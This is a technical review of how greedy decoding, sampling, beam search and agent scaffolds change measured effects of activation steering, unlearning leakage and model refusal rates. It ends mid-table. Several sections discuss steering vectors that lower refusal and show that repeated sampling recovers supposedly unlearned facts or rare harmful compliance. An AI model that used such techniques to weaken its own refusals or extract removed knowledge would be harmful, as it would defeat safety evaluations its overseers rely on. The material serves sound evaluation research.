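Liu generated five answers at temperature 0.1 to each of 397 training questions. Of these answers, 1,111 were correct and 869 were wrong. At each layer, Liu took the difference between the two groups' mean activations as a new vector and compared it with the vector from answers sampled at temperature 0.8. The cosine similarity between the two vectors averaged 0.41 at the three layers where the activations best revealed mistakes, and 0.35 across all 32 layers.

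The vectors' cosine of 0.41 is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. But the vectors are still about 66 degrees apart, and only 17% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Liu tested three explanations other than temperature:

- The mix of mistakes changes. At 0.1 the model gets most of the overthinking questions right, so a larger share of its errors comes from missing knowledge. Giving the 0.8 answers the same mix barely changed their vector (cosine above 0.98).
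- The 0.1 vector comes from fewer answers. Cutting the 0.8 data to the same number of answers also made almost no difference (above 0.99).
- At 0.1, the five answers were all right or all wrong on 47.5% of the questions, so the vector might separate easy questions from hard ones instead of good answers from bad ones. Liu built another vector using only the 208 questions with mixed results, comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Its cosine with the 0.8 vector was still only 0.36 to 0.41.

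These controls make it likely that temperature has a real effect, but the second doesn't account for the number of different questions. The temperature 0.1 data contains five answers, often similar, to each of 397 questions, so it holds less independent information than the same number of answers spread over thousands of questions. Building a vector from answers sampled at temperature 0.8 to those same 397 questions would be a stricter control.

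A classifier also did worse when the temperature changed. Liu trained it to recognise correct answers from the model's activations at temperature 0.8. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher 72% of the time on held-out answers generated at 0.8, but only 61% of the time on test answers generated at 0.1. The test questions were new too, so the temperature change may not explain the whole drop.

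Liu doesn't report steering with the vector from the 0.1 answers, so it is unknown whether a different extraction temperature would change the model's behaviour. Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have similar effects if the component they share produces most of the effect. The result still gives researchers who build vectors from a model's own answers a reason to report the temperature used to generate those answers as well.

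Liu also tried steering only part of each answer. Steering the first half of the tokens lowered accuracy by 11.0 points (p = 0.022), while steering the second half lowered it by 7.0, as did steering the whole answer. The 4-point difference may well be noise, since steering the whole answer includes steering the first half and yet did less harm. The paper gives no sample size for this test. Liu suggests that steering does most damage early on, before the line of reasoning is set, which is plausible because an early change affects everything after it.

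### Behaviour, strength and baseline

The effects that carried over best involved short or simple choices, such as obeying an injected command or picking one of two options. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, since the first few tokens often settle such answers. But USteer's gain also carried over, even though the model wrote about 36 tokens of reasoning and answer. The medical study isn't evidence that long reasoning is more sensitive to the decoding rule, because its steering had no reliable benefit to carry over. A fair test would compare short and long answers for which steering has an equally large effect under greedy decoding.

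For some behaviours, unsteered greedy decoding is not a useful baseline. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, steer several answers to the same question away from each other to make them more varied. Without steering, greedy decoding would produce the same answer each time. They instead compare their method with ordinary sampling at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0.

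Strong steering is more likely than weak steering to pass a sampling check. In the two-token model, moving every margin from −0.5 to +0.5 changed all the greedy answers but only 24% of those sampled at temperature 1. Moving every margin from −3 to +3 would change 91% of the sampled answers. The 20-point fall in the prompt-injection study's main greedy experiment on controlled prompts came at the highest strength tried. The figures above for Qwen3-32B also come from the highest strength, at which the added vector was between 36% and 63% as long as the model's usual activations, depending on the layer, but the Qwen3 study reports the same general pattern when sampling at strengths of 8 and 32.

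Strong steering can also make answers unreadable, and the measured gain depends on how these answers are counted. In the sampled runs on Qwen3-32B, the program could not identify the chosen option in 6.6% of the unsteered answers and 12.2% of the answers steered towards the long term. The reported shares exclude these answers. Counting them as failures reduces the gain from 17 points to 11, with the model clearly choosing the long-term option in about 69% of unsteered answers and 80% of steered ones.

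The unsteered baseline changed with the decoding rule in every study that reports figures. In the prompt-injection study, attack success without steering was 6.1 points higher at temperature 0.7 than under greedy decoding. Comparing the steered result at 0.7 with the greedy baseline would therefore understate the reduction from steering, giving 16.2 points instead of 22.3. The same mismatch would reverse the result for USteer. Steered accuracy at temperature 1.0 is 48.8%, which is 3.3 points above the unsteered model at that temperature but 2.2 points below the unsteered model under greedy decoding. The comparison with greedy decoding still matters to a developer who can choose the decoding rule, because on this task lowering the temperature to zero improves accuracy more than steering does.

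Whether steering has the same effect at different temperatures also depends on how the effect is compared with the baseline. In the prompt-injection study, the fall in attack success grows slightly with temperature when measured in percentage points, but stays at 43% of the baseline. For overthinking, the baseline itself changes with the decoding rule. Most of those mistakes disappear at temperature 0.1, so even a perfect correction would have little left to fix.

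### Which comparisons reach publication

Most of these experiments check whether a result already obtained with greedy decoding also holds under sampling. Yu and colleagues ran theirs to see whether their result depended on greedy decoding, and the Qwen3 study presents its sampled runs as evidence that its greedy result was not an artefact. Researchers have an incentive to include such a check when it supports the main finding, but when it doesn't, they may change the method, leave the check out or mention it only briefly. Klerings and colleagues, for example, report their inconsistent result in one sentence of an appendix. Published comparisons therefore probably make steering look more robust to sampling than it is.

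A second bias works in the opposite direction. Researchers often choose the layer and strength under greedy decoding and then reuse them for sampling. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, for example, gives reproducibility across layer sweeps as one reason for decoding greedily. The chosen settings partly fit chance patterns in the greedy results, so the effect will tend to look smaller under sampling. Searching separately under each decoding rule, as the prompt-injection study does over layers, reduces this bias. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

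Running time also limits the checks. For the two-option questions, the full greedy sweep on Qwen3-32B took about two days. The sampled sweep took about four days, although it covered only seven of the 15 strengths.

The steered models were open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The Qwen3 experiments ran with reasoning mode off, so none of these steering comparisons covers the long reasoning for which Qwen advises against greedy decoding.

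The comparisons also lack random-direction controls. In the Qwen3 study, random vectors shifted the share of long-term choices by at most 5.6 points, far less than the real vector did, but the sampled sweep had no such control. A random vector might disturb a model more under sampling, where small changes in probability can change the text.

The difference between the greedy and sampled effects shows how well an effect carries over, but none of the studies gives a confidence interval for it. In the prompt-injection study, the published rates imply a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points for this difference, if all the groups are treated as independent. Reducing that to 2.5 points, small enough to distinguish a 5-point difference from zero, would take about 1,400 prompts instead of 300. Comparing results prompt by prompt would reduce the number needed, because the same prompts appear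 under every decoding rule.

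## Repeated sampling and beam search

If a model shows some behaviour in 2% of its answers to a prompt, a researcher who samples one answer will almost always miss it. Suppose each answer shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case in n answers is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, that gives 18% for ten answers and 64% for 50.

Not seeing a behaviour in a sample of answers is also weak evidence that the model never produces it. A behaviour that occurs in 6% of answers still has nearly a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50. A researcher needs about 300 answers to the same prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers.

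Counting a prompt whenever at least one answer shows the behaviour also changes the measured effect of an intervention. Suppose a steering vector reduces the share of answers that show the behaviour from 2% to 1%, an effect of one percentage point. With 50 answers per prompt, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour falls from 64% to 40%, an effect of 24 points. With 500 answers, it falls only from almost 100% to 99%, because even the steered model has so many chances to show the behaviour.

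The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and using an average rate across prompts gives too high a result. If half the prompts produce the behaviour at a rate of 4% and the other half never produce it, the average is still 2%, but only about 44% of prompts will produce it within 50 answers.

### How leakage grows with the number of answers

Rare answers matter in unlearning because a single one can reveal what the developer meant to remove. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this risk as the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers. If each answer is scored only as leaking or not, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers leaks.

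A researcher could sample exactly k answers and keep the worst, but that estimate is noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead sample n = 200 answers per question, count the number c that leak, and average over every possible choice of k answers from the 200:

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 4 of the 200 answers leak, the estimate of leak@50 is 69%. This is slightly above the 64% for a known leak rate of 2% because the 50 answers are drawn without replacement from a finite pool.

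The main benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions about 200 invented authors. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to forget 20 of them. The unlearning methods included GradDiff, which trains the model to predict the unwanted answers badly and the other answers well; NPO, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to the original model; and BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO that balances forgetting and retention differently. A separate classifier judged whether each of the model's answers implied the correct answer.

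| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% | 36.4% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO with entropy term | 25.2% | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
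| PMC | – | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | – | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

*Leakage on TOFU at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, from Reisizadeh and colleagues. The last column is the average share of correct answers about authors the model should remember.*

After NPO, greedy decoding reveals the answer to 19% of the questions, and 128 samples reveal it for about 75%. If every question leaked at the average rate of 20.6% per sample, almost all would leak within 128 samples, so the leaks must be concentrated in some of the questions.

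The second row complicates the paper's conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The retrained model was not trained on the 20 authors, yet it "leaks" on 62% of the questions within 128 answers. These leaks must be correct guesses or answers that the classifier wrongly accepts. A model that guesses an author's genre 128 times will often get it right. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model at every k, so its rising score isn't evidence that it kept any of the knowledge. NPO leaks more than the retrained model, by about 4 points with one answer and 12 with 128.

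Guessing also affects the benchmark MUSE-News, which tests Llama 2 7B with questions about BBC articles. One question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The retrained model wrote the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples. The benchmark measures leakage by how many words of the reference appear in the answer. For the existing unlearning methods, leakage rose from 12–29% with one answer to 79–95% with 128. Only leakage above the retrained model's rate, which the paper also measures, would be evidence of memory.

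RULE, the paper's own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds the leaking ones to the training data as answers to forget, and trains again. The resulting model leaks far less than the retrained model. This suggests it has learned to avoid the right answers, which is different from never having known them, though a developer may well want that. The same classifier picks RULE's training examples and scores the result, so leaks it misses could remain after training and go undetected in the scoring.

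A low score can also come from a broken model. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% accuracy, about the same as guessing, at every k and every sampling setting. With "Sorry, I don't know the answer" added as an option, the model picked it 94% of the time, and its open-ended answers were often gibberish.

Top-p mattered more than temperature. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost flat as k grew when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1.0, but it rose with k at temperature 0.2 with no top-p cut-off. A top-p this low makes sampling nearly greedy, as in the steering studies that used 0.3, so most of the 128 draws produce the same answer.

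### One unlikely token, then several likely ones

Reisizadeh and colleagues trace leaks to the first sensitive token. In one MUSE example, unlearning was supposed to remove the fact that a practical driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" a probability of 18%. Once sampling had picked the "4", the next digit had a probability of 64%, and the final zero had 86%. Greedy decoding doesn't output the price if another token is more probable than "4" after the pound sign.

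These figures are averages over the only two of 500 sampled answers that leaked the price. At that 0.4% rate, a user who asked 128 times would have about a 40% chance of seeing the price. An intervention that doubled the probability of the "4" would roughly double the leak rate, though a greedy test might show no change.

The probabilities could rise even without memory of the article. Many prices end in a zero, so a model that was never trained on the article would also predict the last digit easily, just as teacher forcing makes the end of a familiar name easy to predict in editing tests. The 64% for the second digit is stronger evidence of memory. Comparing it with the retrained model's probability for the same digit would show how much of the 64% comes from the article.

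### Making the model less random

A year earlier, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn argued in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) that greedy tests give false assurance about unlearning. They sample many answers to a question and calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next one leaks. When none of n answers leaks, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 11% for 25 answers and 0.3% for 1,024. For graded scores, such as the share of a secret that an answer reveals, they use a more general bound that adds a margin of √(ln(1/α)/2n), where α is the accepted risk of error. With 1,024 answers and α = 0.05, this bound can't fall below about 4%, even if no answer leaks anything.

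One of their tests used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding the knowledge appeared to be gone, but on 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate exceeded 10%. The actual leak rates may be lower, because part of any such bound reflects the limited number of samples. The evidence is clearer for a single TOFU question, for which they sampled 1,024 answers from each model. Pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different spreads of sampled scores.

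Their remedy is to train the model to vary less on the questions it should forget. The entropy of a next-token distribution, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is near zero when one token takes almost all the probability and large when many tokens share it. Scholten and colleagues add two entropy terms to an existing unlearning loss:

loss = unlearning loss + λ_f × (entropy on texts to forget) + λ_r × (entropy on other texts)

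The weight λ_f is positive and λ_r is slightly negative, so training lowers entropy on the texts to forget and raises it a little on other texts. Sampled answers to the sensitive questions then resemble the greedy answer, which unlearning has already made harmless. A second safeguard sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its top tokens exceeds a threshold. As λ_f increased, variation among answers to the sensitive questions approached zero, while the negative λ_r kept answers to other questions diverse.

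Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this hides the knowledge by making the output less diverse, whereas unlearning should preserve diversity and stop the model from ever sampling the sensitive tokens. They also point out that entropy doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so lowering it makes the secret more likely if the secret is still the most probable answer.

In their TOFU test, NPO leaked more with the entropy term than without it at every k. But the comparison put the entropy term at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the loss they describe has no term to preserve diversity on other texts, and they trained this version at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, against 10⁻⁵ for the other methods. Its leakage under greedy decoding was already 25%, compared with 19% for plain NPO, so it had probably unlearned less to begin with. PMC, a later method from Scholten and others, leaked much less, but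 the model's accuracy on the authors it should remember fell from 37% to 24%.

### Refusals in unmodified models

Sampling also changes whether ordinary chat models refuse harmful requests, which matters for any study that steers refusal. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four unmodified models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request counts as flipped if its five answers at one temperature don't all get the same label.

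| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

*Share of requests with at least one differing label among five answers, from Larsen.*

Rounding differences, which can change even greedy answers, explain part of the 7.8% at temperature 0. Llama wrote exactly the same text under all five seeds for 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%. The judge also adds noise, because it ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Qwen 2.5 wrote five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, its inconsistency would account for about 51 of Qwen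 2.5's 81 greedy flips. The rise from 7.8% to 19.4% is therefore better evidence about decoding than either figure alone.

The share of answers that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, so more flips did not mean more compliance. Larsen suggests that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to help with the request.

Larsen argues for repeated sampling by measuring how often a small sample of Llama's answers matches the majority label of all 20. One answer matches for 92.5% of requests, three for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%, and Larsen recommends ten or more for decisions about deployment. With greedy decoding alone, one answer matches the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time, so Larsen recommends only one. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because each small sample is part of the set it is checked against.

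Sampling ten answers will usually show whether a model mostly refuses a request, but it will miss a 2% chance of compliance 82% of the time. Larsen looked at rare compliance separately and found that at least one of 20 answers complied for 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total. Among these, the median expected number of attempts before the model complied was two. Twenty answers are too few to tell whether the compliance rate for the other 87% is zero or a few per cent.

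### Average behaviour and the worst case

*Stochastic CHAOS* takes the strongest position against greedy evaluation. It argues that a language model is a distribution over texts, that a single answer per prompt hides both the model's abilities and its dangers, and that risk estimates from greedy runs systematically miss rare harmful answers. Instead of identical outputs, it proposes aiming for outcome frequencies that stay stable from run to run and meaning that stays stable when the wording varies.

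Its evidence on reasoning comes from about eight open models that answered school maths problems and yes-or-no questions step by step. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding and 8 to 32 times by sampling at a temperature of about 0.7. The paper calls a problem a "collapsed failure" if the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sampled answer is right, and it finds many. It concludes that the models could solve these problems and that greedy decoding prevented them from doing so.

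That conclusion is too strong, for the same reason that the retrained model's leaks don't prove memory. A model that guessed at random on a yes-or-no question would be right at least once in 16 attempts more than 99.99% of the time. The paper requires the written steps to be consistent with the answer, which excludes some lucky guesses, but a model can also write a plausible argument for an answer it reached by chance. The maths problems are better evidence because a correct number is harder to guess.

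Greedy decoding can still be a reasonable guide to a model's average behaviour, as distinct from its worst case. In the TOFU table, greedy leakage is within six percentage points of average sampled leakage for every unlearned model, and the methods rank in the same order. The exception is the retrained model, whose leakage rises from 8% with greedy decoding to 17% with sampling.

Even where the averages agree, the individual questions do not. Reisizadeh and colleagues split the questions by their greedy result after NPO. Those with a safe greedy answer leaked in 10.7% of samples, and those with a leaking greedy answer leaked in only 62.4%. The two shifts nearly cancel out:

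0.81 × 10.7% + 0.19 × 62.4% ≈ 20.5%

A company could use the greedy figure of 19% to estimate approximately how often its users will see a leak. But it couldn't rely on the greedy test for a list of safe questions, because a user who kept asking would get answers to many of the questions on that list.

The average effect of unlearning varies more with the decoding method than average leakage does, because the original model's leakage changes too. NPO lowers leakage by 15 points under greedy decoding but by only about 8 with one sampled answer, or 10 in a second set of runs. Retraining lowers it by 26 points under greedy decoding and by 12 to 14 under sampling. As *Stochastic CHAOS* argues, greedy results can mislead even about averages. Here they overstate the benefit of unlearning by several points, though the benefit remains under sampling.

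Which question matters depends on who can sample repeatedly. Users of a service that decodes greedily can't draw 128 different answers to the same prompt, though they can reword the prompt. Anyone who downloads the weights can sample as often as they like.

### How beam search can reverse a greedy result

Beam search creates a different problem because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences. Suppose that, without steering, a reply opens with token A with probability 0.7 or token B with probability 0.3. The best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. A beam search that keeps two candidates compares 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and returns the text that starts with A.

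Steering then changes the opening probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 and leaves the continuation probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding still picks A, but beam search switches to B because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is greater than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

| Decoding | Replies opening with B, unsteered | Steered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Beam search, two texts | 0% | 100% | +100 |

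*Effect of the same invented steering vector under three decoding rules, in percentage points.*

Greedy decoding switches to B when the logit margin, ln(p_B/p_A), rises above zero. Beam search adds a second term for the continuations, whose probabilities are q_A and q_B:

ln(p_B/p_A) + ln(q_B/q_A) > 0

In the example, the second term is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. Steering raises the margin from −0.85 to −0.41, which is too little to change the greedy choice, but the sum of the margin and the second term rises from −0.26 to +0.18.

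A steering vector can also change the greedy answer without changing the beam search answer. If the best continuation had a probability of 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B, a vector that raised B to 0.6 and left A at 0.4 would make greedy decoding choose B. Beam search would still choose A, because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is greater than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search favours openings that lead to predictable text. A stock refusal is very predictable, so beam search might make a model refuse more often than sampling does, and might hide the effect of a vector that weakens refusal.

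Length also affects which text beam search selects, because every extra token lowers a text's total probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual correction, which divides the sum of the log-probabilities by the text's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. For example, a ten-token refusal with a probability of 90% per token has a sum of −1.05, and a 100-token answer with 95% per token has a sum of −5.13, so the refusal ranks higher without a correction. With a power of 1, the scores are −0.105 and −0.051, and the answer ranks higher. A study that reports only "beam search" therefore omits a setting that can change which text is selected.

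### What little evidence there is

No published experiment appears to compare greedy decoding with beam search on the same steered language model. Evidence on edited models is also limited. Yang and colleagues, for example, used only greedy decoding to generate their edited models' answers.

The nearest case is 2019 work on LSTMs, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) looks back on that work. For each target sentence, the researchers searched for a vector that would make the model write exactly that sentence, then decoded using beam search with a beam of five. The largest model reproduced at least 99% of the tokens. The follow-up on GPT-2, *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), used greedy decoding throughout and also recovered the sentences almost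 perfectly. Because the model and the way of adding the vector changed along with the decoding rule, comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of beam search.

Beam search may add very little to greedy decoding when the target is an exact sentence. If a steering vector gives the whole sentence a probability above 50%, each token must also have a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding produces the sentence. Beam search without a length correction returns it too, because no other text can have a higher total probability. Most current steering vectors target a topic or a habit, which a model can express in many ways, so the two methods can easily produce different text.

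Research on memorisation in unmodified models provides better evidence that greedy decoding misses probable text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 tokens from a training text and checked whether they would continue with the next 50. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of writing the exact continuation, but its greedy continuation differed slightly, so a strict greedy test recorded no memorisation. All the continuations the researchers found within five token edits of the original had a total probability of at least 72%.

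They found those continuations with a beam search that kept 20 texts at each step and considered only the 40 most probable next tokens for each. The last step returns up to 800 candidates with their exact probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the candidates close enough to the original gives a minimum for the chance that sampling would reproduce the passage. The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% by sampling would take about 100,000 samples.

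| Test on OLMo 2 32B | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search | 1.42% | 2.57% |

*Share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that count as memorised, from Cooper and colleagues.*

A passage counts in the greedy row only if the single greedy text matches, while it counts in the beam row if the matching texts together have a probability of at least 0.1%. The gap between the rows therefore reflects the looser threshold as well as the search. Guessing explains little of either row, because the rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended.

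Researchers could run the same search before and after unlearning or steering to see whether an intervention removes a passage or only stops greedy decoding from producing it. A 50-token passage can reach a total probability of 0.1% only if its tokens average about 87% each, so they rank near the top at almost every step, and beam search keeps the top-ranked continuations. The search would work less well for a broad behaviour such as writing rude poems, because the probability is spread over many different poems and a beam of 20 would cover a tiny share of them.

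The lack of beam search experiments matters less for chat than for other uses, because chat systems rarely use beam search. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that sampling has become more common for open-ended text because it gives more varied output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends beam search for translation and summarisation, where there is roughly one correct output. Beam search also takes more computation, with no clear gain in conversation. In *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (2024), Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma measured how closely replies from two Llama 3 models resembled human ones. Compared with greedy decoding, the average score rose by 3.8% with two beams and 1.4% with four, fell by 2.3% with six, and barely changed with eight. A developer who steers a translation or summarisation model has more reason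 for concern, and would have to measure how beam search changes the effect of steering.

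## From chat to tool-using agents

The text that an agent scaffold adds to a model's context can change the logits before any decoding rule acts on them. Pinto tested how much this text changes the effect of steering. In the first version of the study, which appeared in July 2026, Pinto concluded that agents amplify the effect on some models and weaken it on others. In the heavily revised version that later replaced it, Pinto concluded that agents can either amplify or weaken the effect on the same model, depending on the steering strength.

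### One request, two settings

Pinto gave each model the same request as plain chat and as an agent task. The agent version used ReAct, a common format in which the model writes a thought and an action, reads the tool's result as an "observation", and repeats this until it gives a final answer. The tools were dummies that always returned the same results. Pinto mainly measured the refusal rate, which some vectors raised and others lowered. A smaller set of experiments measured sycophancy.

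For the revised version, Pinto checked 1,400 pairs of prompts and found that each pair differed only in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Besides the agent format, the system prompts differed in one way, which was that only the chat version contained an instruction encouraging compliance. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the agent format with the effect of removing that instruction. An earlier test suggests that the instruction matters little, but that test covered only one model at one steering strength.

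Pinto used random-direction controls in both settings and had the program rerun the whole transcript through the steered model at every turn, instead of reusing activations stored from earlier turns.

### Where the agent's different response comes from

The first version compares the two settings by dividing one effect by the other. In the notation used earlier, the agent-to-chat ratio is:

ratio = Δ(agent, α) / Δ(chat, α)

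A ratio of 1 means steering changes the behaviour by the same number of percentage points in both settings. For each model, Pinto combined the results from the steering strengths that had a clear effect in chat but had not yet driven the agent's refusal rate close to zero.

| Model | Agent-to-chat ratio | Unsteered refusal rate, agent minus chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.00 | No clear difference |
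| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.41 | No clear difference |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.26 | −33 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.24 | −32 points |
| Starling-7B | 1.14 | 0 points |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.43 | −52 points |

*Results for vectors that lower refusal, from the first version of Pinto's study. The intervals for the three models in the middle include 1.*

The steering vector's signal persisted through the network despite the agent's longer context. Pinto measured how far the activations in late layers pointed along the vector and found that the agent's values were 0.83 to 1.16 times those in chat. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vector's contribution at the last layer was slightly larger in the agent than in chat at both strengths tested. The signal therefore reached the last layer in both settings, but the model responded to it differently.

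To find out which part of the agent prompt was responsible, Pinto built a series of prompts between chat and agent, each adding one element: a description of the agent's role, the ReAct format, the tool descriptions, and finally a live loop with tool results. On Qwen2.5-7B, the steps together raised the ratio by 0.36. The ReAct format alone raised it by 0.375, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.69, and no other step had a clear effect. The live loop changed it by −0.014. In a later check on Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B, the format also accounted for most of the change.

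So most of the difference between chat and agent appeared before the model had called any tools. Another experiment supports this. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B only until the first tool result arrived, the refusal rate changed by 42.0 points, compared with 47.5 points for steering the whole run. Steering only after the first tool result had no effect. Refusal may be a special case, since whether a model refuses is usually determined near the start. The result could easily differ for a behaviour that depends on what the tools return.

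The direction of the difference also varied between behaviours. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio was 0.78 for sycophancy (interval 0.55 to 1.06) and 1.45 in one of the refusal experiments.

### Why the ratio depends on strength

The first version also contains results at several strengths on Qwen2.5-7B, and the ratio differs greatly between them.

| Vector | Strength relative to the lowest shown | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | Ratio | Agent effect predicted from chat |
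|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers refusal | 1 | 12.3 | 31.3 | 2.54 | 13.7 |
| Lowers refusal | 2 | 33.0 | 48.0 | 1.45 | 32.9 |
| Lowers refusal | 4 | 64.3 | 59.3 | 0.92 | 55.7 |
| Raises refusal | 1 | 25.2 | 92.5 | 3.68 | 25.3 |
| Raises refusal | 1.33 | 73.0 | 96.9 | 1.33 | 72.8 |

*Change in the refusal rate in the intended direction, in percentage points, on 300 requests (first three rows) and 159 requests (last two).*

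Whether the agent appears to strengthen or weaken the effect of the first vector depends on the strength tested. At the lowest strength, the effect is more than twice as large in the agent as in chat, but at the highest it is slightly smaller. The ratio between the two effects falls because stronger steering leaves few refusals to remove. Without steering, the model refused about 72% of these requests in chat and 61% in the agent, so the agent's refusal rate could fall by at most 61 points. At the highest strength, the model still refused about 8% of requests in chat and 2% in the agent, though the agent's refusal rate had fallen by slightly less because it started lower.

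The same limit may have affected Yi-1.5-9B in the first table. Before any steering, its agent refused 52 points less often than its chat version, so steering could lower the agent's refusal rate by at most 48 points, while the effects in chat ranged from 44 to 58 points. This limit can't explain all the differences between models, though, because Qwen2-7B and OLMo-2-7B also refused much less often as agents before steering, and their ratios were still above 1.

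The last column of the table tests a prediction based on Bigelow and colleagues' finding that context and steering both add to the log-odds of a behaviour. If the agent format only changed the starting point, a researcher could predict the steered agent's behaviour by measuring how much each unit of steering adds in chat and adding the same amount to the unsteered agent's log-odds. The predictions were too low in all five rows. The largest error was for the weaker refusal-raising vector. Without steering, the model refused none of the 159 requests in either setting, so the predicted effect was about 25 points in both, but the measured effect in the agent was 92.5 points.

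Pinto estimates that each unit of steering moved the log-odds of refusal about 1.6 times as far in the agent as in chat. The ratio was almost the same for both vectors, although they push in opposite directions and Pinto tested them on different requests. For sycophancy the ratio was 1.02, so the simple additive prediction worked there. In the two-token model, an agent scaffold can change both the margin before steering and the δ that a vector adds to it.

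Llama-3.1-8B behaved in the opposite way. At one strength, the vector raised refusal by 22 points in chat and by about 1 point in the agent, an agent-to-chat ratio of 0.06. At higher strengths, refusal approached 100% in both settings and the ratio was between 1.0 and 1.08.

The revised version tests this dependence across models, with new runs over a much wider range of strengths. Pinto could calculate the ratio reliably enough to score for five combinations of model and vector. In all five, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. Two combinations could have nearly the same ratio even though one needed more steering in the agent and the other needed less. This was fairly rare, with overlapping intervals in nine of the 80 comparisons, but a single ratio isn't enough to tell how the agent's response differs.

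The revision also corrects the first version's conclusion that the effect of steering has "no universal sign" across models. Every ratio in that version was positive, including the 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B, so steering always pushed the agent in the same direction as the chat model.

### Half-effect strength

The revised version replaces the ratio with a different question: how much steering does each setting need? Pinto fits an S-shaped curve with four parameters to the results for each setting. A curve of this kind can be written with the sigmoid function σ from the two-token model:

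B(α) = L + (U − L) × σ(s(α − m))

L and U are the levels at which the behaviour flattens out, s is the steepness, and m is the half-effect strength, where the behaviour is halfway between L and U. Pharmacologists use the same measure, called EC50, to compare the doses at which drugs work.

Llama-3.1-8B had a half-effect strength of 4.84 in chat and 5.85 in the agent, so the agent needed about 21% more steering. For Qwen2.5-7B with a vector that raises refusal, the half-effect strengths were 33.0 and 20.6, so the agent needed about 38% less. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-7B in chat and set the strength to 25 would see less than half of the possible effect in chat, but more than half at the same strength in the agent.

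| Model | Vector | Agent minus chat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raises refusal | +1.0 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
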